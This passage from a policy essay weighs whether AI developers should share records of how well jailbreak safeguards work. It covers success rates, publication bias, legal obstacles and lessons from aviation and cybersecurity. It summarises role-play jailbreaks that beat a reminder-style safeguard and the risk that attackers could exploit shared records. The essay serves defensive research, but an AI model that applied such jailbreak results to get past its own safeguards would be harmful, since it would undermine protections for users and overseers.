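| Date | 10–14 March 2026 | Readers can't tell which attacks were public at the time, or whether the developer has changed the service since |
| Later failures | June: a new role-play worked on 14 of 20 requests. July: 6 of 20 after a change of wording | Other companies go on installing a safeguard that attackers have learned to beat |

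In the completed record, the result looks useful but much less impressive than "reduces jailbreaks to 9%" suggests. The reminder stopped 70% of the fixed attacks that previously worked but only 38% of the adaptive ones, and it more than doubled refusals of harmless requests.

The precision of this estimate depends heavily on the number of requests. With 300 in each run, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 15 to 27 points. If the developer had tried only 20 in each run and the successes had fallen from six to two, the interval would run from a 5-point rise to a 43-point fall.

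A hospital with a different model could not assume it would also get 9%. But its engineers would know to test the reminder, to make the June role-play one of the first attacks they try, and to check whether the chatbot still answers questions about overdoses. Most of this information has to come from the developer, since outside testers usually can't measure a commercial product's undefended rate.

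### What developers could learn from each other

The simplest benefit of sharing records is that developers can avoid repeating each other's mistakes, such as OpenAI's failed repair in July 2026. Security researcher Jeremiah Fowler, quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), expects shared evidence to reduce duplicated defensive work.

Muncaster also quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who thinks reports of near misses would be the most valuable because nobody publishes cases in which an AI agent tests a boundary and fails. In some of these cases a safeguard worked, and the incident databases lack such cases.

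Shared records could also correct the false impression readers get when developers publish only their successes. Suppose ten developers try the same safeguard, it works on three of their models, and only those three developers publish. Readers see three successes out of three, when the true figure is three out of ten. Even if a safeguard is useless, when 20 developers test it and each test has a one in 20 chance of showing a benefit that isn't there, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

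The third benefit of sharing is enough data to learn when a result carries over from one model to another, which no developer can collect alone. Xu and colleagues' results for the self-reminder were 91% on Llama and 31% on Mistral, and a developer with a third model can predict almost nothing from those two figures.

Records from more models would help mainly by letting someone look for what separates the high results from the low ones. More figures alone would not help much, because the models really do respond differently. If 20 records had the same spread as those two, a standard 95% prediction for the next model would be the average plus or minus about 90 points, which rules out nothing. But suppose ten of the 20 models had received a particular kind of safety training, and the reminder stopped an average of 75% of attacks on them, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The prediction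 for another model with that training would then be 75% plus or minus about 19 points, which is precise enough to be useful.

A search through 20 records will turn up some coincidental patterns, so someone would have to check any pattern against new records. There may be no strong pattern to find, since choosing safeguards by how similarly two models behave has given only small gains so far. A large collection of records would help either way, because developers who knew that prediction doesn't work could stop relying on it and spend the money on testing.

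### Could the records do harm?

Safeguard results depend on the model, so a developer who relies on another developer's record may choose a worse safeguard than it would have found alone. But most deployers would otherwise have to rely on a research paper that tested the safeguard on one or two old models. A record that includes the model and configuration at least lets readers see how the tested system differs from their own. The risk would be greater if an exchange averaged its records into a single score for each safeguard, because the average would hide how results varied between models.

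Attackers could also use the records. If an entry showed that adaptive role-play still works 42% of the time on a named product, they would know where to start. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving prompts out of the records and restricting access. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange collections of jailbreaks, which would be far more useful to an attacker than a table of success rates. Sharing safeguard results within a closed group would therefore probably add little to the risk they already accept.

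That reply works less well for a public database. Some of the Forum's tools and resources are too sensitive to publish, so it plans to share them with selected organisations, which may not include a small hospital. As a compromise, developers could wait until they have repaired or retired a system, then publish the kind of attack and the change in its success rate. This would not work for open-weight models, because old copies stay in use.

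Another worry is that all developers would adopt the safeguard with the best record, and one new attack could then work against all of them. In an invented example, five developers each have a filter that a new attack has a 10% chance of beating.

| Invented figures | Five different filters | The same filter everywhere | A better filter everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack beats a given filter | 10% | 10% | 4% |
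| Average number of systems it beats | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance that it beats all five | 0.001% | 10% | 4% |
| Chance that it beats at least one | 41% | 10% | 4% |

If the five different filters fail independently, as the table assumes, the objection is right that a shared filter makes a simultaneous failure far more likely. This would be very bad for a company that switches to a second developer's model whenever the first one fails. But someone who wants weapons instructions needs only one model to provide them, and five different filters give that person five chances. For this kind of harm, a shared filter could be safer, at least until attackers notice that beating it would get them into every model that uses it and put much more effort into beating it.

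The objection is a good reason to combine a shared safeguard with others that differ between companies, but a weaker reason to keep outcomes secret. Companies that buy the same guard model already share a weak point. If they shared records, they would at least learn when the model failed elsewhere.

### Developers may report only their successes

Voluntary records would probably have the same bias as published papers. A company about to launch a model has more reason to share a test in which its new filter stopped 95% of attacks than one in which it stopped 10%. If so, the shared records would make safeguards look more dependable than they are, and adding more records would make people more confident in that mistaken view.

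Medical researchers partly solve this problem by registering drug trials before they start. Developers could do the same by telling the exchange which safeguard they were about to test, on which model and against which attacks. If a developer registered 12 tests and reported four results, readers would know that eight were missing. The exchange could also show other companies' results only to members that had reported their own. Neither rule would stop a developer from running a private trial first and registering only the tests it expected to go well.

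Outside testers would be harder to influence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with several clients could test the same safeguard in the same way on each client's models, though its contracts would probably have to change before it could share the results. Hashim and colleagues also describe three bills in Congress that would create a federal regulator to oversee evaluations of advanced models. Two would have independent organisations do the testing, while the third, the SAFE AI Act (unrelated to the proposed exchange), would put government evaluators inside the companies. Any of these could produce comparable results from several developers, but the developers would benefit only if the law also let them see each other's results.

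### Competition law and liability

Agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law, so companies may avoid useful cooperation for fear of an investigation. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of a 2025 joint safety evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models they had already released. It cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may limit cooperation on unreleased models.

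A bill by Senators Schiff and Banks, introduced in July 2026, would give developers a defence in court if they had worked together in good faith on certain security risks. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) argues that legal uncertainty discourages cooperation on "threat assessments, testing, or safeguards", which would seem to include records of which safeguards worked. But Kitson lists the covered risks as biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, so records of self-harm safeguards would probably get no protection.

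Developers may not need a new law to share records of which safeguards worked. For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), competition experts considered whether AI companies should get an antitrust exemption if they agree to slow down or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought the authorities could usefully offer guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the US Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. If existing law can deal with agreements to hold back products, as most of these experts thought, it should also be able to deal with exchanges of test results, which are much less suspect. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

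One of the Chamber's experts also warned about industries that set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If three large companies shared records only with each other and then wrote their own safeguards into a standard, smaller rivals would have good reason to complain. An exchange could avoid most of these problems by admitting smaller developers on the same terms, leaving out prices and launch plans, and covering only released models, which are also the ones deployers need to know about.

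Liability is probably a bigger obstacle, since a record of a failed safeguard could help a plaintiff just as a written warning about a jailbreak could. The Forum acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and recommends that taking part not trigger a duty to report to regulators. The SAFE AI Act would add to this legal risk by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

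A developer that doesn't share a test result still has it in its own files, and a court can usually order it to hand over relevant documents. Sharing makes the result easier to find, but the developer already knew it. Lawmakers could also bar plaintiffs from using the shared record itself as evidence while leaving the developer liable for the harm. This would protect developers less than immunity, and it may not be enough to persuade a cautious legal department.

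### Aviation and cybersecurity

Supporters of sharing often point to aviation, where pilots and others can confidentially report their own mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA. The system has received more than one million reports. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a commentary on SAFE, attributes this to three features: the data is held by NASA rather than the regulator, people who report are protected from penalties, and NASA removes their names. TinyFish argues that SAFE has none of these features. The SAFE draft does promise confidentiality and independent governance, but it leaves members' existing legal obligations in place, so a company could still face penalties for what it reports.

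A million reports show that people trust the aviation reporting system enough to use it, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Flying has become much safer since the system began in 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and it is hard to separate the system's effect from theirs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to draw lessons about design, such as how to handle near misses and when to make reporting compulsory. It is therefore better evidence about how to build an exchange than about how much harm one would prevent.

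Cybersecurity is the closer legal precedent, because US companies already have an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Lawfare, a legal publication, suggests this exemption as a model for AI. The effects of this sharing are also difficult to measure, since companies that join a sharing centre probably take security more seriously in other ways. Counting the warnings a centre sends would not show how much sharing helps, because a member may ignore a warning or may already have blocked the attack.

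If a bank learns that criminals are using a particular internet address, every other bank can block that address and get much the same protection. Sharing jailbreaks is fairly similar, since any developer can test a prompt that worked elsewhere. Sharing safeguard results is different, because the same instruction may protect one model and do little for another.

When one airline finds a fault in a type of aircraft, the warning is useful to every other airline that flies that type. AI developers each build their own models and replace them every few months, so a lesson from one company's model may not apply to another's. But thousands of deployers use the same few models, which makes their position much more like that of the airlines. An exchange of safeguard results might therefore work best at first among companies that have built products on the same version of the same model. Using the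 same version would remove the largest source of doubt about whether one company's results apply to another, but the companies would still have to record their configurations, since the system prompt alone can make a large difference.
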